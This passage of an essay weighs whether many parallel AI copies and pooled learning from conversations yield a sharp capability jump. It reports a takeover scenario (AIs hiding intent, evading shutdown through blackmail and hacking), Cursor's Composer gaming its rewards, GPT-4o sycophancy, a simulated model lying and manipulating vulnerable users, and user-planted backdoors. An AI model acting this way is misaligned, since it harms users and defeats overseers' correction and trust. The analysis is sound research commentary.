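He starts with a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The amount of computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's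 working-age population.

This is about 170 times Steinhardt's forecast. Karnofsky's and Steinhardt's figures for running one copy are fairly close (Steinhardt's imply about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second), so most of the gap comes from Karnofsky's training run, which is 100 times larger. Under Steinhardt's square-root rule, a model trained with 100 times the computing should need ten times as much computing to run, so there would be about 18 million copies. That is still a very large workforce, but only about a third of 1% of the working-age population.

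Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks they could soon number in the billions. In a later interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he discussed tens or hundreds of billions. At that scale, AI systems would in a sense be a majority of the world's population, or would at least do most of its thinking.

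People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would mostly behave well while businesses and armies came to depend on them, and wait for an opportunity to act together. They would first need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might use promises or blackmail to get people to rent servers for them, or make it look as if they were doing their normal work on a company's machines. From there, a hidden population could make money and develop weapons. Karnofsky admits the details are speculative.

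The scenario depends on the copies cooperating, which Karnofsky assumes from the start. In a footnote, he suggests that they could coordinate by emailing one another, but this explains only how they would cooperate, not why. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI systems, so none could dominate. He replies that this balance won't help if the AIs on every side share goals that conflict with humanity's and are willing to work together. He is right that it wouldn't help in that case, but a critic would question whether the AIs would be willing.

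Copies with the same weights can have different aims. One instance may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, and if both were trained to serve whoever they work for, they will be opponents. Bostrom's copy clan needs a common goal for the world, such as "let us control this company", and a shared tendency to be helpful or ambitious is not enough.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, is less reassured by this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he accepts that AI systems could have a very wide range of motives. But he says that companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them, and that many systems may derive from a few base models. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that there would be about ten separate minds if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of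 their one to three best AIs.

There may be far fewer independent sets of motives than there are instances. But a million copies with the same tendency to cheat could each cheat on their own task without ever cooperating. To act together, they would also need a way to communicate and some reason to trust one another.

Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on a large number of copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to his essay, finds an AI takeover plausible but expresses doubt that hundreds of millions of copies are critical to it. Karnofsky also describes a version in which people run very few AIs. One of them breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some human allies and uses the money it earns to run more copies. That AI has to be good enough at hacking and persuasion to do this before it has many copies.

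Amodei describes the danger as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of instances running on the chips that trained them. He asks what a national security adviser should make of 50 million such people suddenly appearing somewhere in the world. His argument differs from Karnofsky's because, in his scenario, each instance is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. It combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so it can't show what copying alone would do.

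### Firms that copy their best people

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel applies the argument to business by imagining companies in which AIs do every job, though he says he is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. He thinks people pay too much attention to how smart each AI will be and too little to what companies could do by copying them.

A human company has to find talented people and train them. An AI company could make a million copies of its best engineer, each with the judgement and unwritten knowledge that took the original years to acquire. It could afford to train that engineer much more deeply than it would any human employee, because it could spread the cost over all the copies. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once.

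Patel expects the largest change in management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't read every piece of code or answer every customer, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could do both and follow one strategy. Patel argues this would remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. He adds that the copies could merge what they learn, but the plan for copying staff and managers does not depend on merging.

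He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" between the copies, because they could exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words. A commenter under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubts that a billion copies would form one coherent superintelligence. He sometimes can't follow code he wrote the night before, and he expects copies of a language model to have similar trouble understanding each other without the original context. Direct exchange might solve some of this, but the copies would have to send much more than their conclusions.

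Another copy of a top engineer would cost somewhat more than the pennies Patel suggests. At Milkweed's conversion rate, with chips at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, an hour of expert work costs about a dollar. Any company would pay that for a top engineer, but a million copies working 2,000 hours a year each would cost $2 billion. Patel also thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI executive alone, so the copies would have to compete with that executive for chips.

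Better internal communication favours bigger companies, and a firm that can copy any worker has less reason to buy from others. But Patel also sees limits to how large such a firm could grow. A very large firm can lose touch with what customers want, and he thinks profits and losses would still have to correct it. He adds in a footnote that the principal-agent problem would get worse at the top, where AI managers would know everything about the company and shareholders would know almost nothing.

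Patel also expects a larger AI workforce to produce more new ideas, because larger human populations have historically done so. However, a commenter under *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had stayed roughly the same. He blamed the decline per scientist on the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies that shared information better than scientists do might overcome the problem of organisation, but not the shortage of easy discoveries.

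## The argument that parallel running will not produce a sharp break

A sceptic can accept that providers will run millions of instances at once and still doubt that AI systems will suddenly pull far ahead of people. Four arguments support that doubt: organisations already do what the instances do, real practice takes time, some skills may leave little room for improvement, and adding workers does not make each one more capable. Some count mainly against pooled learning and others mainly against the argument from copies.

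### Organisations already hold thousands of conversations

Plenty of organisations have far more practice than any con artist, the human Steinhardt compares to a model that talks with a million people. A call centre whose 1,000 agents each spend 1,000 hours a year on the phone has a million hours of conversation annually, as much as Steinhardt imagined a model having in an hour. Canvassing firms and political parties also send out many people with a script.

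These organisations pool what they learn, but slowly, and they lose much of it along the way. A supervisor listens to recordings, notices that callers stay on the line longer when they hear the price early, and rewrites the script for everyone. The script conveys the words but little of the timing or tone. The best agents often can't explain what they do, and the organisation loses their skill when they leave.

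Big political parties don't seem to show any sign of superhuman persuasion, as they should if practice on this scale produced it. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* quotes a 2023 paper in which Bai and colleagues note that political campaigns' efforts at persuasion typically have little or no effect.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread about as gradually as electricity did, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. A call centre can use the same models to write its scripts and coach its staff, so a fair comparison would be between the AI and a call centre with those tools. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who expect AI to dissolve human institutions and leave only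 progress behind.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true almost by definition. If the unit is a person plus an AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. The reply gives chess as a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and in 2017 he was still arguing that they beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had stopped contributing around 2013.

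Pooled learning would also remove most of the loss of experience that limits a call centre, since new instances don't have to learn from a script. The history of organisations is therefore weak evidence about systems that can share experience without putting it into words. The small effects of campaigns are harder to dismiss, because they may come from a limit in the audience, which better sharing among the persuaders would not change.

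### Practice arrives at the world's pace

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and that practice needs real problems, which arrive one after another in real time. He disputes the idea that AI systems could reach superintelligence by improving themselves inside a data centre, but his argument applies just as well to a million copies of a system with nothing to practise on.

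He first argues that for most jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice but no trace of someone doing the work, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, since the code is the work. For most other jobs, the ability to learn more from each example doesn't help, because the record contains no examples.

Reed argues that simulated practice won't fill the gap either, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task if it never sees the real results. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing. When Reed plays Twilight Imperium,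 a board game that lasts about twelve hours, his strategy is useless after about five minutes, even though he spends weeks planning it.

More instances help with part of this problem. Suppose it takes a time d to find out whether an approach worked. Over a period T, a developer gets

successive rounds of learning = T ÷ d

however many instances are running. A million instances can try a million approaches in each round, but none of them can build on results that haven't arrived. If the result is whether someone donates within ten minutes, there can be 144 rounds in a day. If it is how people vote in an election held every two years, there are five rounds in a decade.

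This is a serious difficulty for the argument from copies, at least for work such as drug trials, where a million researchers may all have to wait for the same patients. It is much less of a problem for pooled conversations. Reed thinks superintelligence will require deploying AI widely among real people, and companies have already deployed chatbots that way. He names Patel as someone who holds a version of his view. They differ mostly over speed, since Reed expects deployment to be laborious and expensive.

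He also doubts that researchers isolated in a data centre could perfect a method of continual learning, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. A company with a billion users has such problems, if it can tell which answers helped.

Developers can sometimes avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), start-ups give their forecasting programs snapshots of old data, have them predict events that have since happened, and repeat the exercise as often as they like. This works because an election result doesn't depend on the program's forecast. It wouldn't work nearly as well for persuasion, because a saved conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to a different reply.

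Narayanan and Kapoor expect technologies like generative AI to spread over decades. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) list "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect, such as the need for companies to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Their original essay cited a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

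*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that the survey leaves out companies' automated use of the models, and that smartphones and social media spread widely within years. It adds, fairly, that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what the technology can do. The camps partly agree about the near term. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written jointly with people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to keep failing at some routine tasks and to remain unsuitable for uses that need very high reliability through at least 2029.

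The speed limits give little reassurance about manipulation, however, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Anyone with access to a model can use it to try to deceive strangers. For misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences.

### Some skills may have a low ceiling

Practice stops helping once a performer is close to the best possible result. Nobody can become superhuman at noughts and crosses, because any careful adult can already avoid losing.

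The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks there may also be a fairly low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. As McKenna describes his work, people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning they look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. Evolution would have favoured this because listeners who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. People still get tricked, but propaganda and advertising usually change attitudes only a little. McKenna concludes that AI may never be significantly more persuasive than people.

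But that vigilance evolved for dealing with other humans. A person can notice a salesman's commission or a nervous answer, but may find it harder to suspect a chatbot that has helped with their tax returns for a year. Some people may also be unusually easy to influence, even if the average effect is small. If only one person in 100,000 were highly persuadable, a system with a billion users would still reach 10,000 of them.

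McKenna's own worry is that a few powerful companies or governments could supply most of the arguments people hear. That would greatly change who influences the public, even if each argument was no better than a human's.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the idea of a ceiling to many other skills. They think there are few real tasks in which human limitations are so severe that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. In other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning randomness that no amount of skill can remove, and they think people are already near the limit. They made testable predictions about two such skills, forecasting and persuasion.

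*AI is Not Normal Technology* questions whether anyone can recognise such a limit while still performing below it. Human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy for reasons unrelated to randomness, and DeepMind's AlphaFold then reached about 90%.

### The forecasting prediction after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They meant particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. AI could therefore match the best human forecasters without disproving the prediction.

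The closest test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI programs, or bots. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it selects using other questions. A score of zero means the two teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

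| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports all six scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Nine of the ten professionals each beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

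The more famous result comes from the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of its seasonal contests for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that contest at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

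Winning the Cup is less decisive than it sounds, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the questions covered only about four months. The Cup also has fewer serious competitors than entrants. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd against 1,130 people, and *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such wins to "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

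A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound.

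Some of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market's current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters, both human and AI, and found none that reliably beat that price after allowing for the number of tests. That could mean the market is near the limit of what anyone can predict. But one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a real prediction market, so AI can sometimes find wrong prices. Speed probably explains much of his success, since a program can search hundreds of markets for mistakes.

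At the end of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held. *AI and Its Consequences*, a critical response, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI by the end of November. The best summer bot beat six of ten professionals, but it was the best of 274 bots, so its result was partly luck, and the human team still finished very slightly ahead. The tournaments also mix geopolitics with questions about car deliveries and oil prices, so they don't test exactly what was predicted.

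If AI draws level with human forecasters in 2026, that doesn't show that forecasting has a ceiling near human ability, because AI would also draw level on its way past people. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out both possibilities. Daniel Reeves points to a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on sports results and film revenues. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so even a large improvement in forecasting will look small. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. Harder kinds of question could show the difference sooner. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also on Astral Codex Ten, that experts told him in November 2026 that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at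 questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

### What would refute the persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". To refute it, an experiment would have to show an AI getting people to do something clearly bad for them, since changing an answer on a questionnaire wouldn't count. The AI would also have to beat trained human persuaders, ideally a team with simple software, by a meaningful margin when they attempt the same thing with similar people.

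Their essay criticises existing tests for requiring too little of participants. One set of tests cost some participants nothing, while others were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests can show at most that AI is good at getting people to do things they don't much mind doing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the evidence is already turning against the prediction. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates, and it mentions several suicides that have been linked to chatbots. Neither example meets the conditions. The debates measured opinions, not acts against a person's own interests. The suicides were terrible acts of that kind, but a link doesn't establish how much the chatbot contributed, and there is no comparison with a trained human.

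A direct test may never happen, because no ethics committee would let researchers talk people into serious harm. Fraud probably offers the best indirect evidence. Investigators could compare how much money AI-run and human-run scams take per person contacted. Comparing totals would not work, since an AI could steal more by contacting more people without being more persuasive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also leaves out much of what people fear. Voting for one candidate instead of another usually isn't clearly against a voter's own interest, so an AI could be far better than any campaigner at winning votes and the prediction would still be true.

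### More workers are not better workers

Even if a skill has no ceiling, adding more equally skilled people may not help. Bostrom's distinction between collective and quality superintelligence allows for this, though he did not use it to argue that AI will stay near the human level.

In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. He won in 62 moves, but the game was unusually hard for him because the voters had advice from several strong young players and discussed the moves at length. The crowd played much better than its average member, largely because it had a way to find and follow its best members.

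The Metaculus results are similar, and show that a larger group can easily do worse than a smaller one. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The bots were different programs of unequal skill, so the results don't show how 274 copies of the best bot would have done.

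De Neufville gives the best reason to think that quantity can still make up for quality. He used to believe that AI would struggle at forecasting because its judgment was worse than a person's. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for a proper analysis. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. AI instances trying to persuade someone could research that person and draft many replies before sending one, but the extra drafts would help only if the instances could tell which reply was best.

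Some of the larger claims about teams of AI agents are hard to check. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the work. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can make progress for long periods without getting stuck.

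*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes a thought experiment in which a million copies of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, work together at machine speed. Such a group would surely be formidable, but the thought experiment, like Amodei's country of geniuses, assumes extraordinary ability from the start.

### Three questions that divide the two sides

Both sides could accept every number given so far and still disagree about three things.

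The pooled-learning argument applies to current systems, rather than future ones, only if developers already train on conversations. Even then, it matters how much of the useful experience gets into the weights and how quickly.

Steinhardt's argument depends on a model continuing to learn from conversations well after it has more experience than any call centre. If later conversations mostly repeat earlier ones, or if Mercier is right about how hard people are to persuade, a model could absorb a century of conversation every hour and still be only about as persuasive as a very good human.

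How much copies of an AI system can achieve together depends on whether they can divide the work, catch one another's mistakes and recognise the best result. Karnofsky's argument depends only on this question.

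## Do AI systems learn from all their conversations together?

To some extent, they already do. OpenAI trains new versions of ChatGPT on conversations people had with earlier ones, and the company behind the code editor Cursor has updated its models from live use several times a day. These methods are slower or narrower than the one Steinhardt imagined, in which a model learns from a million conversations while they are still happening. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model has a way to turn information in its context into lasting changes to its weights.

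### Four routes from a conversation to later replies

If a model's weights stay fixed, a user's correction helps only until the conversation ends. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual situation, in which the experience a model gains from use is wasted.

Memory features carry notes into the same user's later conversations, but not into other users' conversations. A developer could let many instances read the same notes, which would pool some experience without any training. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a related kind of agent, which learns from feedback on its work while its weights stay frozen.

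A developer can also keep the conversations and use them in its next round of training. All users then get the newly trained model, but usually after weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in the year after May 2024, or about one every ten weeks.

The fastest way to share lessons across conversations is to keep updating a model's weights from live use and release each new version immediately. Few companies are known to do this.

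| Route | Delay | What other users gain |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | Seconds, and the effect ends with the conversation | Nothing |
| Personal memory | Until the same user's next conversation | Nothing |
| Logs in a later training run | Usually weeks to months | Whatever the new weights retain |
| Frequent updates from live use | 1.5 to 5 hours at Cursor | Whatever the new weights retain |

Both routes that change the weights count as pooled learning. Three months of logs may contain an enormous number of conversations, but they all record how people responded to the old version.

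### What the companies allow themselves to do

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that this sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats or, by default, on data from business customers or from software that uses its models through the API. OpenAI's guide to consumer data explains that memory has its own setting, so users can turn off training and still have ChatGPT remember them.

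Anthropic, which makes Claude, moved closer to this in 2025. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked users of its consumer plans to decide whether it could train on their chats, and gave existing users until 8 October. It keeps the chats for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presents this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interprets the new terms as a change from asking permission to assuming it unless the user objects. Business and programming-interface traffic is still excluded from training, as it is at OpenAI.

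Users still had that control in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists some exceptions. The company may train models for its safeguards team on conversations that its systems flag for safety review. If a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

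Google also lets people choose whether it uses their activity in Gemini, its chatbot, to improve its AI. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* identifies the switch as "Keep Activity". When the switch is off, Google doesn't use the chats to develop Gemini, but it still stores them for 72 hours.

These documents describe what the companies may do, but not how many conversations they train on or how they choose them. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages its successors learn from.

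The exclusion of business data hardly matters for Steinhardt's argument, because personal chats are probably the best source of lessons about dealing with people. It matters much more for the idea that AI will learn every job in the economy, since most of that work happens in the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out. Patel expects AI companies to try to get this data by giving discounts to firms that allow training, and perhaps by keeping their best models from firms that refuse.

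### Learning when users ask again

Permission to train on conversations is of little use unless the conversations show what to improve. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues looked for such evidence in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share |
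|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Users very rarely say that a reply was good, but in more than a quarter of messages they ask again and reveal something about what they had wanted. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share is 83%. If ChatGPT's users behaved the same way in June 2025, they sent almost 700 million such messages a day.

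Jin and colleagues turned the conversations into training data in two ways. In one, called User-Guided Rewrites, the model revises its reply using the user's follow-up, for example by adding statistics if the user asked for them. Training then makes the revised reply more likely and the original less likely.

Their other method, User-Based Rewards, works even when the user never commented. The model writes 64 replies to the same request, and a second model scores them for quality and for how well they fit a summary of that user's preferences. Training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

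The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Before training, an AI judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. After training with rewrites, and with a summary of each user's preferences in the context, it preferred them 54.9% of the time. In blind comparisons, ten people preferred the trained versions' replies to the untrained model's nearly three times out of four.

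The study also reports that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This gain came from simulated conversations rather than WildChat, because the researchers had no public collection of real users discussing hard problems. They had simulated users point to a faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, without correcting it. Scores rose in science and general knowledge as well as in maths, so fairly limited feedback can apparently teach something general. But the simulated users knew where the mistakes were because human experts had already marked them, and a real person who needs help with a maths problem often can't find the mistake.

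WildChat is also a fixed set of old conversations. Jin and colleagues did not release their improved model to collect reactions to it and train again, although they expect such a loop to bring major gains. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies with replies from Llama, to avoid training on another company's output, so the users in the data were often reacting to a reply that Llama had not written.

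The raw feedback was rather poor, since some users had given harmful feedback and others had contradicted their earlier requests. The rewrites raised the score on users' requests by 23.4 points when a filter removed bad examples, but by only 2.5 points without the filter.

A developer also has to decide how widely each lesson applies. Someone who writes "shorter, please" may want short emails but long explanations, and other users may not share either preference. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes a method that works out when a piece of feedback applies before using it to change the model's weights, so that one person's correction doesn't alter unrelated replies.

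### Live updates in a code editor

Cursor releases improved models and trains on how users react to them. Its Tab feature guesses a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company sees which suggestions people accept.

In a simplified version of the training, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

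0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion when the chance of success is higher than that and to stay silent otherwise. The real formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

The calculation is only valid for reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model seems to have learned mainly to withhold suggestions that they would have rejected.

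*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

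This is pooled learning in a working product, and the gains were modest. In a comparison with real users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less time. These are the company's own figures, for a model that had already been trained extensively, and other products might have more room to improve. Still, billions of tokens of fresh experience per update have produced nothing close to the jump in Steinhardt's argument.

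Composer also learned ways to avoid losing points. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model gave a tool an invalid command, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. At another stage, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the rewards both times.

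Programming suits this kind of training because feedback comes quickly. Most Composer users react within an hour, and their projects show whether they kept the code. Evidence that a chatbot has persuaded someone seldom comes so quickly.

### What feedback can teach by mistake

Users' approval is easy to collect, but using it can go wrong, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI realised over the weekend that something was wrong and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

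Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

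The update had passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it decided to trust the users over those testers. But when training has rewarded a model for being liked, a trial that measures whether users like it can't do much to reveal sycophancy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already demonstrated worse effects in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, it told users it had booked their flights when the booking had failed. It also encouraged users to take drugs or turn to violence if they seemed to want encouragement.

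The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations easy to win over with harmful advice. In a system with a billion users, that share would be 20 million people. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave bad advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

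Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from lying, and the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

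Experiments with simulated users can't show how many real people are so easy to win over, or how they would respond. But one of the experiments comes close to what Steinhardt feared. Some simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, and gave better feedback if they went ahead. During training, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. The model had learned to change what simulated users did, though nobody had set out to train it to manipulate them.

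### Forgetting, sabotage, privacy and merging

Training a model on new material changes weights that also store old knowledge. If the new material contains no French, the training does nothing to preserve the model's French. Researchers call severe loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that researchers first saw it more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

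The usual remedy is to mix old material with the new. A reader of Transformer's article argued, reasonably, that developers can continue from the existing weights and mix in only some of the old data, though the article says they have to retrain a model on everything it already learned. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) aims to make this more efficient by condensing all the earlier data into a handful of examples. On average across five collections of text, the method beat its competitors, but the task was sorting texts into categories, which is much simpler than holding a conversation.

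Other work is even more basic. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which a model learns 20 facts, one at a time, and researchers check after each whether it can still use the earlier ones. That is far fewer facts than come up in a day of ChatGPT conversations.

Google researchers have tried redesigning the model so that new information doesn't immediately overwrite the old. In Hope, their system published in late 2025, some weights change quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material. A standard model that learned both from its context forgot the first language when it started learning the second. A version with three of Hope's memory levels kept nearly all of the first. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told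 Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The largest version built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

Sabotage is harder to measure. Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. If a million users contribute equally to an average, each has a millionth of the influence on ordinary replies. But a saboteur can choose a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, so no other user's data will counteract it. Williams and colleagues point out that a user could even plant a backdoor by accident, by rewarding behaviour that then appears only with people who match that user's profile. Filtering out harmful conversations helps against crude attacks, but the training data for a backdoor may look harmless.

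OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* describes tools that filter or disguise sensitive details. Anthropic also promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. But a model that has already trained on a conversation keeps what it learned, so users have less time to delete their conversations if a company trains on them quickly.

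Merging becomes a problem if each user or company has its own version of the weights. Hinton's averaging starts from identical copies and combines small changes, but it may not work for copies that have learned separately for months. For example, a toy model could have two weights and output their product. Both weights start at 1, and training should raise the output to 4. One copy gets there with weights of 4 and 1, and another with 1 and 4. Averaging the copies gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, which produce an output of 6.25 instead of 4.

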